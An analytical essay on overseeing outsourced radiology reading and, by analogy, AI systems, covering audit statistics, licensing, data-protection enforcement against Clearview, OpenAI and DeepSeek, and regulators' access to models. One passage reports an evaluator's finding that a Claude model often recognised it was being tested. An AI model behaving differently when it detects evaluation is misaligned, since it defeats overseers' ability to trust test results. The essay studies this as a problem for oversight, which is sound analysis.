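where p is the share of reports with a serious discrepancy and n is the number of reports in each group. With 3 of 61 and 2 of 49, that is √(0.00077 + 0.00080), or about 4 percentage points, five times the difference itself. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. The audit is therefore compatible with Alliance's rate being almost 9 points higher than the hospitals' or about 7 points lower. The formula is rough when there are so few errors, but exact methods are no more helpful, since they allow each service a true rate anywhere from 1% or less to about 14%.

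If the reviewers had marked one of the three Alliance errors as minor, Alliance's rate would have been 3.3%, below the NHS's rate instead of above it.

A larger audit could have settled more. Suppose 4% of NHS reports contain serious errors, and the auditors want an 80% chance of detecting a contractor whose rate is twice as high. They need about 550 reports from each side. To detect a contractor with a rate of 5%, they need about 6,700 from each. Alliance was contracted to do roughly 2,500 scans a week by then, so specialists, who were already scarce, would have had to reread more than two weeks of its entire output. A health service can realistically run an audit large enough to detect a doubled error rate, but probably not one large enough to detect a slightly higher rate.

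### How the reviewers disagreed

The second problem was that the reviewers disagreed. The hospital's report on one NHS patient missed a slipped disc far to the side of the spine. Two of the four reviewers noticed the disc and gave the report 1 out of 5. The other two also missed it, and gave the report 3 and 4 for unrelated reasons. With only those two reviewers, the audit would not have recorded the mistake.

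A "discrepancy" is therefore a disagreement between two readers, and the second reader may be the one who is wrong. This affects every discrepancy rate in radiology, including those that reading companies quote to customers. Using several reviewers helps but multiplies the cost.

The comparison had other weaknesses. It emerged during the audit that the district hospital, short of staff, had sent a few of its own reports abroad, so the NHS side of the comparison was not entirely NHS work. The reviewers' form also had a box for the type of site, so reviewers may well have known whose report they were marking. The published averages for the 61 Alliance scans rest on 212 separate scores. Several scores for the same scan are less informative than the same number of scores for different scans, so tests that treat every score as independent overstate the certainty of small differences. This especially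 affects the gap in language, which only just passed the usual test of significance.

The most important caveat is that the contractor got the easier cases, because its patients had to be fit enough to walk into a van. Almost all of its head scans were normal or nearly so, and the reviewers saw no life-threatening condition in any Alliance patient. The sample included no brain tumours, so the audit could not show how the readers in Belgium would have handled one.

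The Royal College of Radiologists admits most of this, including that nobody knew whether the hospitals it had sampled were typical of the NHS. Its conclusion that Alliance was "broadly comparable" to an ordinary district hospital is fair if it means the auditors found no large difference. The change in reporting time is much firmer evidence, because a drop from 9.5 days to two is far too big to be an accident of sampling and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

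### Did the audits improve the reports?

*Performance Improvement in Reporting MRI* (Golding, Webster and Dixon, 2009) describes three years of annual audits in which independent observers scored randomly chosen scans and sent their findings back to the providers. The average score rose from 3.79 to 4.76 for clinical opinion and from 3.88 to 4.81 for language. By the third year, scores matched those of academic centres. The first-year figures are almost identical to those of the January 2005 audit, so this is evidently the same programme.

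Golding and colleagues credit the audits with the rise. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group of unaudited providers, and the contractor was changing its readers during the same period. Alliance also had a commercial reason to improve, since the NHS was about to put a second round of scanning contracts out to tender. The feedback probably worked partly because the customer saw it too. Golding's two co-authors had some stake in a good result, since Dixon was the service's guardian and Webster managed diagnostics contracts for the health department, but independent observers did the scoring.

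Rare, dangerous mistakes need individual inquiries rather than audits. Dixon and Webster (2007) reported that relatively few life-threatening errors had come to light in 250,000 scans, and that each had led to an intense inquiry. An inquiry can examine one case far more closely than an audit can, but somebody has to notice the error first, usually because the patient got worse or another doctor reviewed the case.

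In the early years, local radiologists repeated many of the readings because the referring doctors did not know the person who had signed the report, or found its style unfamiliar. Someone local also had to reinterpret scans for the meetings at which hospital specialists discuss difficult patients, because the foreign radiologists could not attend. The health department eventually paid hospitals something towards this work. The repeat readings amounted to an informal and very unevenly distributed second check, and nobody seems to have collected the results.

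Dixon and Webster also point out that an accurate report can still mislead. Some general practitioners received complicated reports and could not tell whether the findings were serious or normal for the patient's age. An audit that counts only missed abnormalities would not catch this problem.

Doctors' opinions of outsourced reports stayed low. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Teleradiology and outsourcing census*, carried out in late 2009, 122 cancer specialists worked in hospitals that outsourced radiology reports and had a view on their quality. Of these, 92 thought the reports were worse than local ones and two thought they were better. Their view is more persuasive than that of radiologists, who could lose work to outsourcing. Still, only a third of those invited replied, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey. The doctors were also judging reports from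 many companies, most of which used radiologists in Britain.

Of the 169 departments that responded to the census, 63 (about 37%) had outsourced some reporting in the previous year, but only 10 used remote double reading to monitor quality. Seven of the 63 did not know whether the readers were in Britain.

Singapore planned to test more systematically. Clinics had to check their foreign readers, and the government announced that it would also run regular randomised quality tests and audits of all radiology readings, according to Levy and Yu. That appears to include readings by Singapore's own radiologists, which is a better design than testing only the foreign ones, because an error rate is hard to interpret without a local rate to compare it with. Levy and Yu give no results, so it is hard to say how well the plan worked.

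They are sceptical about sampling in general. A factory can measure a few parts and infer that the rest are sound because the same process makes them all, but a professional handles a series of special cases, so good marks on a few scans don't prove that a radiologist is competent. They are right about individual readers and unusual scans. But a large random sample still gives a reliable error rate for the whole service, which is mostly what a government needs when choosing between providers.

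### Readers whom no inspector could visit

The NHS could audit Alliance because the contract gave it the scans and reports, but a regulator would have had more difficulty. AuntMinnieEurope's *Royal College gets tough on overseas teleradiology* (2014) reports that the College complained publicly in June 2014 about a gap in the rules. Doctors practising in Britain must register with the GMC, hold its licence and go through revalidation, a periodic check that they are still fit to practise. Radiologists who read British scans from abroad did not have to do any of this.

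The law on this point looks much the same today. The GMC's *Doctors working overseas* explains that a doctor whose job is based wholly outside the UK needs no British licence but must meet whatever rules apply there. This is in effect a place-of-provider rule without the EU's minimum standards. In 2004, Alliance's radiologists were on the register because the NHS required it by contract, although British law did not.

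The second gap was in checks on the companies. The Care Quality Commission registers and inspects health providers in England. Its *Turner Diagnostic Centre Quality Report* (2019) records that in July 2019 inspectors visited a scanning centre that Alliance runs at Colchester General Hospital and rated it "Good". They would not have had the same authority to inspect a reading room in Spain.

The College issued 13 principles. It rejected the EU's directive, which at that time let the radiologist's own country set the rules for British scans, and it wanted patients told when someone outside the local service would read their images. One principle addressed a weakness in private auditing, where one hospital's audit would otherwise protect only that hospital. If a hospital found a problem with a remote reader, the company was to deal with it before moving that reader to another hospital.

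Reading companies replied that they already did all this. In *The U.K.'s great teleradiology debate* (2014), McInnes, a senior adviser to the firm Telemedicine Clinic, wrote that it used only GMC-registered radiologists, turned down 15% to 20% of applicants, and had a second radiologist read 40% of its routine work and every British body scan done on call. If those figures are right, the company checked a much larger share of its readings than the government had checked of Alliance's. But it chose the second readers, kept the results and had an obvious interest in them. McInnes also argued that a team wide awake in Australia was safer than a tired radiologist at home. That may well be true, and a published audit could test it.

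In *Telemedicine doctors abroad don’t have to register with the GMC*, FitzGerald called for legislation requiring the GMC to regulate everyone who cares for British patients, wherever the doctor is. A reply pointed out that, taken literally, this would cover a doctor in another country who treated a British tourist.

Britain has so far relied on professional standards and on duties placed on the buyer. *Standards for the provision of teleradiology within the United Kingdom* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2016) calls for remote readers to be on the specialist register and to have the same quality checks as the hospital's own staff. But the document makes clear that these standards are not regulations, so a hospital that ignored them would not automatically be breaking the law.

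The care regulator's rules are binding and work much as Singapore's rule did. Under the CQC's *Scope of registration*, a company in England that reads scans for a hospital must register in its own right. A subcontractor abroad cannot register because it is outside the CQC's remit. Instead, the CQC holds the English provider that signed the contract accountable for the service, including the arrangements for checking its quality. If a company moves its reading room from England to Barcelona, the CQC can no longer inspect it, and the hospital has more checking to do.

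### A clean record in the register

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) repeats the College's position that anyone who writes a radiology report should be registered with a British regulator "and in good standing". A newspaper investigation the same month showed how much good standing depends on what the regulator knows.

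*U.K. newspaper exposes scandal of European radiologist* (Ward, 2025) summarises an investigation by The Times. In 2021 the Swedish authorities found a radiologist incompetent in ways that could endanger patients and put the doctor on probation for three years. They revoked the doctor's licence in June 2023, and Norway did the same soon afterwards. Throughout this time the doctor remained on the GMC's specialist register without restrictions, and from 2022 the doctor read scans for Hexarad, a British teleradiology company.

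Hexarad confirmed that the newspaper's account was accurate. The company had relied on the GMC's register and on declarations the doctor had signed, most recently in June 2025, that there had been no investigations or suspensions anywhere. It suspended the doctor when The Times contacted it, then dismissed the doctor and began an extra review of all the scans.

So neither the register nor the company's regular appraisals caught the problem for more than two years after Sweden had acted. Sweden and Britain appear to have had no working equivalent of the American compact's sharing of disciplinary records. In Sweden, according to The Times, colleagues had spotted the mistakes in time to prevent harm, which is the kind of check a remote reader has least of. A routine audit of the doctor's British work might have found a high error rate without information from Sweden, but given the sample sizes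 above, it would have needed several hundred scans read by that doctor.

### When the reader is a program

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates the use of AI rather than its sale, so a company that only supplies software to a hospital does not need to register. But some hospitals now send scans to a company that runs its own AI on them and returns the results. If the hospital does not independently review those results, the CQC considers that the company is probably carrying out the diagnosis itself and will need to register.

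Suppose a hospital in Leeds sends its chest X-rays to such a company, and nobody at the hospital looks at them. If the company is in Manchester, it has to register, and inspectors can examine how it works. If the company is in California, the rule for foreign subcontractors presumably applies, and the hospital alone must answer for the quality of the readings.

The hospital can avoid the question by having a radiologist review each result. The College's 2025 standards call for this anyway, as a named human author must check and approve everything that AI contributes to a report. The College also warns against using AI-generated formats to "imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". But it is hard to tell whether a review is independent in practice, and radiologists are poor at noticing when the AI is wrong.

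Measuring the error rate should be easier for a program than for Alliance's radiologists. One version of a program can read 6,700 old scans overnight, so the test need not be limited to one week's work. People still have to decide the right answer for each scan, which is expensive, and experienced radiologists will disagree. An update also makes the old result out of date. A hospital can run such a test itself if it has the scans and the developer allows it, and the legal position matters for the second condition.

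### Inspecting factories abroad

Regulators of drugs and medical devices have dealt with foreign producers for longer. The American regulator, the FDA, inspects factories in other countries, although it has no power to force its way in. Under section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug or device counts as adulterated if the factory that made it delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so the FDA can turn it away at the border.

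This is the same mechanism as a state licence for a radiologist in Sydney. It works less well for software, because a program delivered over the internet doesn't go through customs. The FDA would have to act against the company's business in the United States or warn hospitals to stop using the product.

Repeated inspections are also expensive for regulators and manufacturers. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the results of one audit, which an approved private organisation carries out at the manufacturer's expense. Each regulator still makes its own decisions, much as American states issue their own licences under the compact.

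The single audit examines how a company designs its products, handles complaints and corrects faults, but it does not measure how often the products are right. Two companies could both pass even if one's software missed twice as many bleeds as the other's, so a hospital would be wrong to treat a pass as evidence of accuracy. The Alliance audits, by contrast, checked the results but not how the company chose or supervised its readers.

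### Who can insist on seeing a model

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require developers of general-purpose AI models to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is obeying the law, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office test the model. The office can also test models to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce these rules, a year after the developers' duties began.

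A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the model. These are serious threats to a large American company with European customers, but much weaker ones to a small developer with no European business. Open-weight models are an exception because the AI Office can download and test them without asking anyone, although the training data and records stay with the developer.

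Article 92 is also limited to models on the European market. A developer may use a stronger model internally for months before releasing anything, and the AI Office might have no right to see the model during that time.

Britain's AI Security Institute began as a government body without statutory powers, and it has tested American models with the developers' cooperation. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, when ordinary customers could not have tested them.

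An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, a problem that auditors of radiologists rarely had. Apollo Research, a British organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did so. If a model behaves well in a test that it has recognised, it is difficult to know how it would behave in ordinary use. Golding and colleagues avoided this problem with their randomly selected scans, because a radiologist reading a scan had no way of knowing that an observer would later mark the report. The equivalent for AI is to sample the system's everyday output, which requires access to the records of the developer or the operator.

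Private evaluators also depend on the developers' consent. METR, a nonprofit in California, has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's.

| Who checks | What they can see | Why the provider lets them |
|---|---|---|
| FDA inspectors | Foreign factories and their records | The product loses the American market otherwise |
| EU AI Office | Documents and the model itself, for models on the EU market | Fines, or restriction of the model |
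| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes before release | The developer agrees |
| METR and Apollo Research | Models, on terms the developer accepts | The developer agrees |

Regulators have the legal authority to station examiners inside large banks, but METR can test an unreleased model only if the developer invites it. An evaluator that depends on invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, as Telemedicine Clinic's second readers presumably had with the company that paid them. A developer that published its terms of access in advance would find it more embarrassing to withdraw the invitation after a critical report.

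An evaluator working with the developer's consent can test a model before any customer uses it, whereas the AI Office's legal power has so far started only when the model reaches the market. Most other governments have neither kind of access directly. If METR finds a problem in California, a hospital regulator in Singapore or Nairobi learns about it only when METR publishes.

Governments outside the EU could copy the NHS and ask for access as customers. Alliance accepted a guardian, repeated audits and a British register because the health department was paying it £95 million. A health service buying an AI system for all its hospitals could write into the contract that the developer must give outside testers access and supply a sample of everyday results each year. A developer would probably rather lose a sale to a single clinic than accept the same condition.

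## Data protection law as a lever over foreign providers

The NHS could set terms for Alliance because it was the customer. A hospital that sends a scan abroad also transfers the patient's personal data, and privacy regulators have power over that transfer even when no medical authority has power over the radiologist who reads the scan.

A doctor based wholly outside Britain needs no British licence to read British scans, so medical law does little to stop that work being done in Bangalore. When Indian firms tried to enter the British market twenty years ago, data protection law looked like the stronger barrier.

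### A country without adequate protection

Firm B, the Indian company that could not get malpractice insurance for its American overnight reads, later turned to Britain. Levy and Yu report that it opened a British office with an Indian hospital company and won work reading scans for Alliance. The office employed only radiologists trained and registered in Britain, but Firm B planned to move the reading to India once enough Indian radiologists had joined the British specialist register. One industry observer expected the NHS's next scanning contracts to pay so little that companies which only read scans would struggle to make a profit. By paying Indian salaries, Firm B could have bid less than companies that used European radiologists.

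The obstacle was the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which then applied in Britain and prohibited sending personal data to countries outside the Union that did not protect it adequately. Firm B and its partner had already met the requirements of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and of a British information-security standard. That didn't help, because adequacy depended on India's laws, however careful an individual company there was.

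Patients could consent to the transfer, but Levy and Yu point out that asking for consent would have made them think about foreign doctors, which they had not needed to do before. American hospitals had mostly avoided that conversation, since patients whose scans went to Sydney at night often did not know it.

The firms were too pessimistic when they told Levy and Yu that they had little recourse. The directive also let a sender rely on contract terms that bound the recipient to protect the data, and the European Commission had published approved wording in 2001. The data rule was only one of Firm B's problems, because the firm still lacked enough registered radiologists in India. Levy and Yu do not identify any contract that Firm B lost because of the rule.

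Even so, the rule was well suited to a cross-border trade because it bound the sender. If Alliance had sent scans to Bangalore without the necessary safeguards, the British regulator could have acted against Alliance without needing any authority in India. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps the same structure. *Teleradiology*, Gibson's guide for investors and health providers, still lists data-sharing arrangements, patient notices and consents among the things to check before buying such a service, particularly when the radiologists work from home.

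### A threat from Pakistan

American law allowed hospitals to send records abroad but left them responsible for those records. Moore and colleagues warned American practices that HIPAA still applied when they hired someone overseas, and that they should probably expect to be "held jointly responsible" for violations, no matter who caused them.

In October 2003, an incident in medical transcription, the typing up of doctors' dictated notes, showed why the warning was needed. Hospitals had begun to send this work abroad too, and a transcriber in Pakistan emailed the medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), with real patients' records attached. "Your patient records are out in the open," she wrote, according to *A tough lesson on medical privacy* (Lazarus, 2003). She said a subcontractor owed her money and threatened to publish more records online unless the hospital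 found him and made him pay.

A transcriber in Pakistan threatened to post medical information from the University of California, San Francisco, whose hospital had no contract with her. The hospital had hired a company in Sausalito, California, that it had used for 20 years. California Healthline's *Transcriber Threatened To Post Medical Information From University of California-San Francisco* traces the work from that company to a transcriber in Florida, then to another in Texas, and finally to the woman in Pakistan. She withdrew the threat after she received some of the money she demanded, but the hospital had no practical way to make sure that she had deleted the files.

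Records were also at risk in a shorter outsourcing chain. The same month, workers in Bangalore threatened to expose confidential files unless their employer, an Ohio transcription firm that served several Californian hospitals, paid them. California Healthline's *Indian Workers Threaten To Expose Confidential U.S. Medical Files* reports that the firm's chief executive testified to Californian lawmakers the following March about how the industry protected outsourced records, and did not mention the incident.

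California Healthline's *Editorial Calls for Legislation To Address Privacy Issues Related to Medical Records* describes a *San Francisco Chronicle* editorial, which argued that enforcing American privacy protections "becomes much dicier -- if not impossible" once the data is overseas. This was true for the woman in Pakistan, but regulators could still reach the hospital. Joint responsibility gives a hospital a reason to find out who its contractors use, though it works poorly if the hospital doesn't learn that a fourth party is involved until that person emails it.

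### Clearview's unpaid fines

Data regulators were better prepared than most authorities when AI companies began selling worldwide, because the GDPR was already in force. Article 3 extends the law to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Regulators can fine these companies and order them to stop using people's data.

Clearview AI, a New York company, was one of the first targets. It collects photographs of faces from the public internet and sells access to them, mainly to police forces. A customer uploads a picture of someone and gets back similar faces with links to where they appeared. By 2025 Clearview said it had more than 60 billion images.

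| Regulator | Date of decision | Fine | What it ordered or punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to delete Italians' data |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Issued an enforcement notice over images of UK residents |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Ordered Clearview to stop collecting data without a legal basis and to delete what it had |
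| France | April 2023 | €5.2 million | Punished Clearview for not complying with the October order |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Issued four orders, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties |

The EU fines on Clearview total €95.7 million. The regulators' main complaint was that Clearview had no legal basis for processing biometric data, here the measurements that identify a face. The Dutch regulator also counted the company's failure to appoint a European representative as a separate violation, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*.

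Clearview argued that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no presence in the EU, Compliance Week reported. It called the Dutch decision "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. It did not formally object to that decision, so it lost the right to appeal. The Austrian privacy group noyb says that Clearview challenged none of the EU fines. An investigation by Solomon (2025) found that Clearview had not paid its fines and had apparently not deleted European data.

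The Italian regulator was still trying to notify Clearview properly three years after its decision. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that a member of the authority was working with the US Federal Trade Commission on this. Even with proper notice, a regulator would find it harder to collect a fine in America than an injured patient would to collect damages, because the usual state laws on enforcing foreign money judgments exclude fines and other penalties.

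Fines can go unpaid for years even when a company has a European office. Ireland's regulator supervises many American technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but received barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each Irish fine before the company has to pay it. These companies have assets in Ireland, so the regulator can expect to collect any fines the court confirms. The regulators that fined Clearview cannot expect to collect unless it decides to do business in Europe.

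### What the British tribunal decided

Clearview appealed the British fine and at first won. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Information Commissioner, held that the regulator had no jurisdiction. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that the tribunal found Clearview's customers were all police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, or their contractors, and that such work fell outside the GDPR and its British version.

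The Upper Tribunal reversed this on 6 October 2025. The case turned on an exclusion for activities "outside the scope of Union law" and on what it means to monitor someone's behaviour. Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) sets out three conclusions:

- The exclusion covers activities that EU countries have kept under their own control. It does not cover a private company because its customers are foreign governments.
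- Monitoring includes automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone may later use to profile a person. Nobody has to be watching.
- The law also covers a company whose processing is related to monitoring that somebody else carries out.

The last conclusion matters most for AI. A company that decides how to use people's data can come under British law because of what its customers do, even if neither the company nor its customers are in Britain. A developer that builds a database or model from British people's data and sells it abroad for surveillance could not avoid the law just because its customers carry out the surveillance. This is a very strong form of the place-of-patient rule, since the person in the patient's position may never have heard of the provider.

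The Court of Appeal may overturn the ruling. The tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, and the court heard the case in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that Privacy International, a charity supporting the regulator, argues that Clearview must lose if the judges find that it monitors people itself. If they find that only its customers do, they must decide whether its work for foreign governments puts it outside the law's scope.

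Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The company evidently takes the deletion order more seriously than the £7.5 million fine. But it has ignored similar orders from EU regulators and kept trading, so its response to losing is hard to predict. The Upper Tribunal decided only that the regulator had the power to act. If its ruling stands, the First-tier Tribunal still has to decide whether the fine and the enforcement notice were justified, and the regulator would then have to collect any fine from a company in New York.

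### Customers and managers within reach

Some regulators have targeted Clearview's customers, who are local and so easier to reach than the company itself. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview in the Netherlands and warned of "hefty fines" for companies that worked with it, according to Fortune (2024). Sweden's regulator had already fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the service. A ban on use is easy to enforce but does limited damage to Clearview, which was not offering its services in the EU by the time of the Greek decision.

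The Dutch authority also said that it would investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers in Austria, where some violations of data law are crimes. The complaint is a long way from a conviction, but if prosecutors take the case and win, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. Only managers who want to visit would then have something personal at stake, as a radiologist in Sydney does with a state licence.

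Clearview did change its conduct in the United States, where it has money and customers. In May 2022, the month of the British fine, it settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under an Illinois law on biometric data. In the settlement, which an American court could enforce, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies nationwide access to its database.

### Italy switches off ChatGPT

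On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced an emergency order for OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time. The Garante argued that the company had no legal basis for using personal data on such a scale to train its models and had not told people it was doing so. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

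OpenAI said it believed it was following privacy law, but it blocked Italian users. The Garante then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published more information about how it used data, gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline.

The fine came much later, in December 2024, when the Garante ordered OpenAI to pay €15 million and run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question, implying revenue of a little over €750,000. It appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

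So the block changed the product in a month, though it cost OpenAI very little in Italian sales, while the fine brought in nothing. OpenAI might have made similar changes without the block, because other European regulators were also starting to ask questions about ChatGPT and it wanted to sell throughout the EU. But the timing and the close match between the Garante's list and OpenAI's changes are good evidence that the block at least sped them up.

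During the investigation, OpenAI set up its European headquarters in Ireland. Under the GDPR, the regulator where a company has its main European office leads cross-border cases, so the Garante passed its file to the Irish regulator for any violations that were still continuing. A foreign company that opens an EU office therefore gives regulators assets they can seize, but it also chooses which regulator it mainly deals with.

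### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a chatbot that became one of the most downloaded apps in many countries within weeks. According to its privacy policy, it stored users' data in China. Three regulators responded with different tools.

The Garante asked the companies behind DeepSeek what data they collected and on what legal basis. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data at once. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Clearview had replied in much the same way, but DeepSeek lost an easy way to reach new Italian users that Clearview had not had.

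South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission worked with DeepSeek. The company appointed a local agent, admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law, and accepted the commission's recommendation to suspend new downloads from 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The text users typed went to a cloud firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. As with UCSF's patients, information that Korean users had entrusted to one organisation ended up with another.

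DeepSeek said it had used the cloud firm to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped sending the text on 10 April. The commission told it to have the transferred text destroyed and to establish a legal basis for later transfers. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks. Of the DeepSeek cases, this one produced the clearest change in how the company handled people's data, and the commission achieved it without collecting a large fine or blocking existing users.

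Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on the rule that had worried Firm B. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to stop sending Germans' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did not comply. In her view, it had not shown that the data was as well protected in China as in the EU, partly because Chinese authorities have wide powers to obtain data from companies.

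On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Act requires a platform to consider such a notice promptly but leaves the decision to the platform. Google said it was reviewing the notice. Neither company announced a removal in the weeks that followed, so this case is much weaker evidence than the Italian and Korean cases that regulators can use app stores to act against foreign providers.

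Apple and Google were in a similar position to the American hospitals that chose which overnight readers to admit. But an app store has less to lose from one questionable chatbot than a hospital had from a bad reader, and it may not want to judge whether Chinese law protects Germans' data.

### When a block is a real threat

A country can threaten to cut off a chatbot company because the company needs users and reaches them through a website or an app. European regulators cannot do this to Clearview, because their residents do not use its service. Clearview needs only their photographs, which it can collect from New York.

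Blocking also causes problems that a fine does not. Italians who used ChatGPT lawfully lost it for a month before the Garante had reached a final decision on whether OpenAI had broken the law. A company under pressure to get back online may accept conditions that it could have defeated in court. But users can get round a block with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country, and removing an app from a store does not delete copies already installed.

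The size of the market matters too. OpenAI had earned less than a million euros in Italy but could expect other EU regulators to follow the Garante. A threat from a small country outside a bloc like the EU would be much weaker, because the developer could stay out of that country's market.

### Does data law test the right thing?

Complying with data protection law does not ensure that a medical service is accurate. A scan can be sent with full consent, over an encrypted connection, to a radiologist who misses the tumour. The EU's transfer rules would have made it hard for Firm B to send British scans to an excellent radiologist in Bangalore, but would not have hindered sending them to a poor one in Belgium. Likewise, a regulator that asks where a chatbot stores its conversations does not learn how often its medical advice is wrong.

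The narrowness of data protection law is a good reason not to treat data regulators as general supervisors of AI, but the law does reach some false outputs. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, cited that requirement in its 2023 order because ChatGPT had given false information about people. The requirement is of little use for most errors, though. It covers a false statement about a named person's criminal record, but it may not cover a chatbot's recommendation of the wrong dose of a common drug, because that error may not involve anyone's personal data.

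Data law also bars companies from letting software alone make decisions that significantly affect someone's life. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million because its software had shut drivers out of their accounts and the company had not told them enough about it (Gore-Langton 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). This rule is close to what matters to the rejected job applicant in Lisbon, but it tests how the company reached the decision, so a firm could comply by having an employee review each case and still deactivate the wrong drivers. Uber's European head office is in Amsterdam, which makes its fine much easier to collect than Clearview's.

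Keeping patient data private does not make a model safer. A German hospital could download one of DeepSeek's open-weight models and run it on its own computers. No patient data would go to China, so Kamp's objection would not apply, but the model would make the same mistakes as it does on DeepSeek's servers.

Other authorities have to deal with those mistakes. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. It closed the case after DeepSeek agreed to make the warnings clearer.

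## Where radiologists and AI systems differ

A clearer warning to users was enough to close DeepSeek's Italian consumer case. A radiologist who kept inventing findings could not satisfy a licensing board with a warning, because the board can end the radiologist's right to practise. Boards, insurers and hospitals designed their controls on overseas scan reading for a person with a career to protect. AI systems differ from that person in several ways that each weaken more than one of those controls.

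### No career to threaten

The threat of losing an Ohio licence, and the income from it, gives a radiologist in Sydney a reason to be careful, but an AI model has no income to lose. *AI in Radiology* adds that a program may be able to account for its output but cannot be culpable, because it lacks free will and consciousness.

Regulators therefore have to threaten the developer with penalties, which a company can usually withstand better than a person can. The AI Act caps its fines, while a suspended radiologist loses all her income from that state. The developer's engineers also have no licences to lose, and the company can release a successor to a discredited model under a new name.

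Banning a model from the market is the closest equivalent to suspending a radiologist, but regulators have more reason to hesitate. When Ohio suspends one radiologist, the reading company gives the scans to another. If a country banned a model that hundreds of its hospitals used, they would all need a replacement at once. The developer knows this, so the threat of a ban becomes less believable as the model becomes more widely used. That is probably a bigger problem than the model having no career to lose.

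Withdrawing a model can be far more thorough than suspending a doctor. After Sweden revoked a radiologist's licence in 2023, the doctor went on reading British scans until 2025. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can switch it off for every customer on the same day. This works well for removing a bad reader, but it does less to make anyone careful beforehand. A law could require each developer to name a manager who would personally face penalties, though that manager might also live abroad.

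### One fault, many scans

Suppose a hospital sends out 1,000 scans, and each has a 1% chance of a serious miss. The average number of misses is 10, whoever reads them. How far the actual number strays from 10 depends on whether the misses come together. The variance of the total is

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

where n is the number of scans, p is the chance of a miss on each scan, and r is the correlation between misses on any two scans. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of people's ratings of AI, gives the same formula for an average, and multiplying by n² turns it into the formula for a total.

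If r, the correlation between misses, is 0, a miss on one scan doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next. If r is 0.1, a miss on one scan raises the chance of a miss on any other from 1% to about 11%. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical spread around the average.

| Correlation (r) | Average misses | Standard deviation | Chance of no misses at all | Unrelated scans that would be as informative |
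|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | Under 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 65% | 10 |

The chances of no misses come from the beta-binomial model, in which the miss rate varies between batches of scans. At a correlation of 0.1, about two batches in three contain no misses, while about one in 40 contains 100 or more. The software would then look perfect to most hospitals, but a few would have a disastrous number of misses.

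If errors are as strongly correlated as in the last column, 1,000 scans from one batch give an auditor about as much information about the software's general miss rate as ten unrelated scans would. The auditor would learn more by taking a few scans from each of many hospitals.

Software's errors become correlated when many scans share a cause of error, such as a faulty update, a new type of scanner or a kind of patient missing from the training data. Reading a lot of scans is not enough to correlate them. If the software misses a steady 1% of a random mixture of scans, its errors are as independent as a radiologist's. The figure of 0.1 is an illustration, and the real figure may be much lower.

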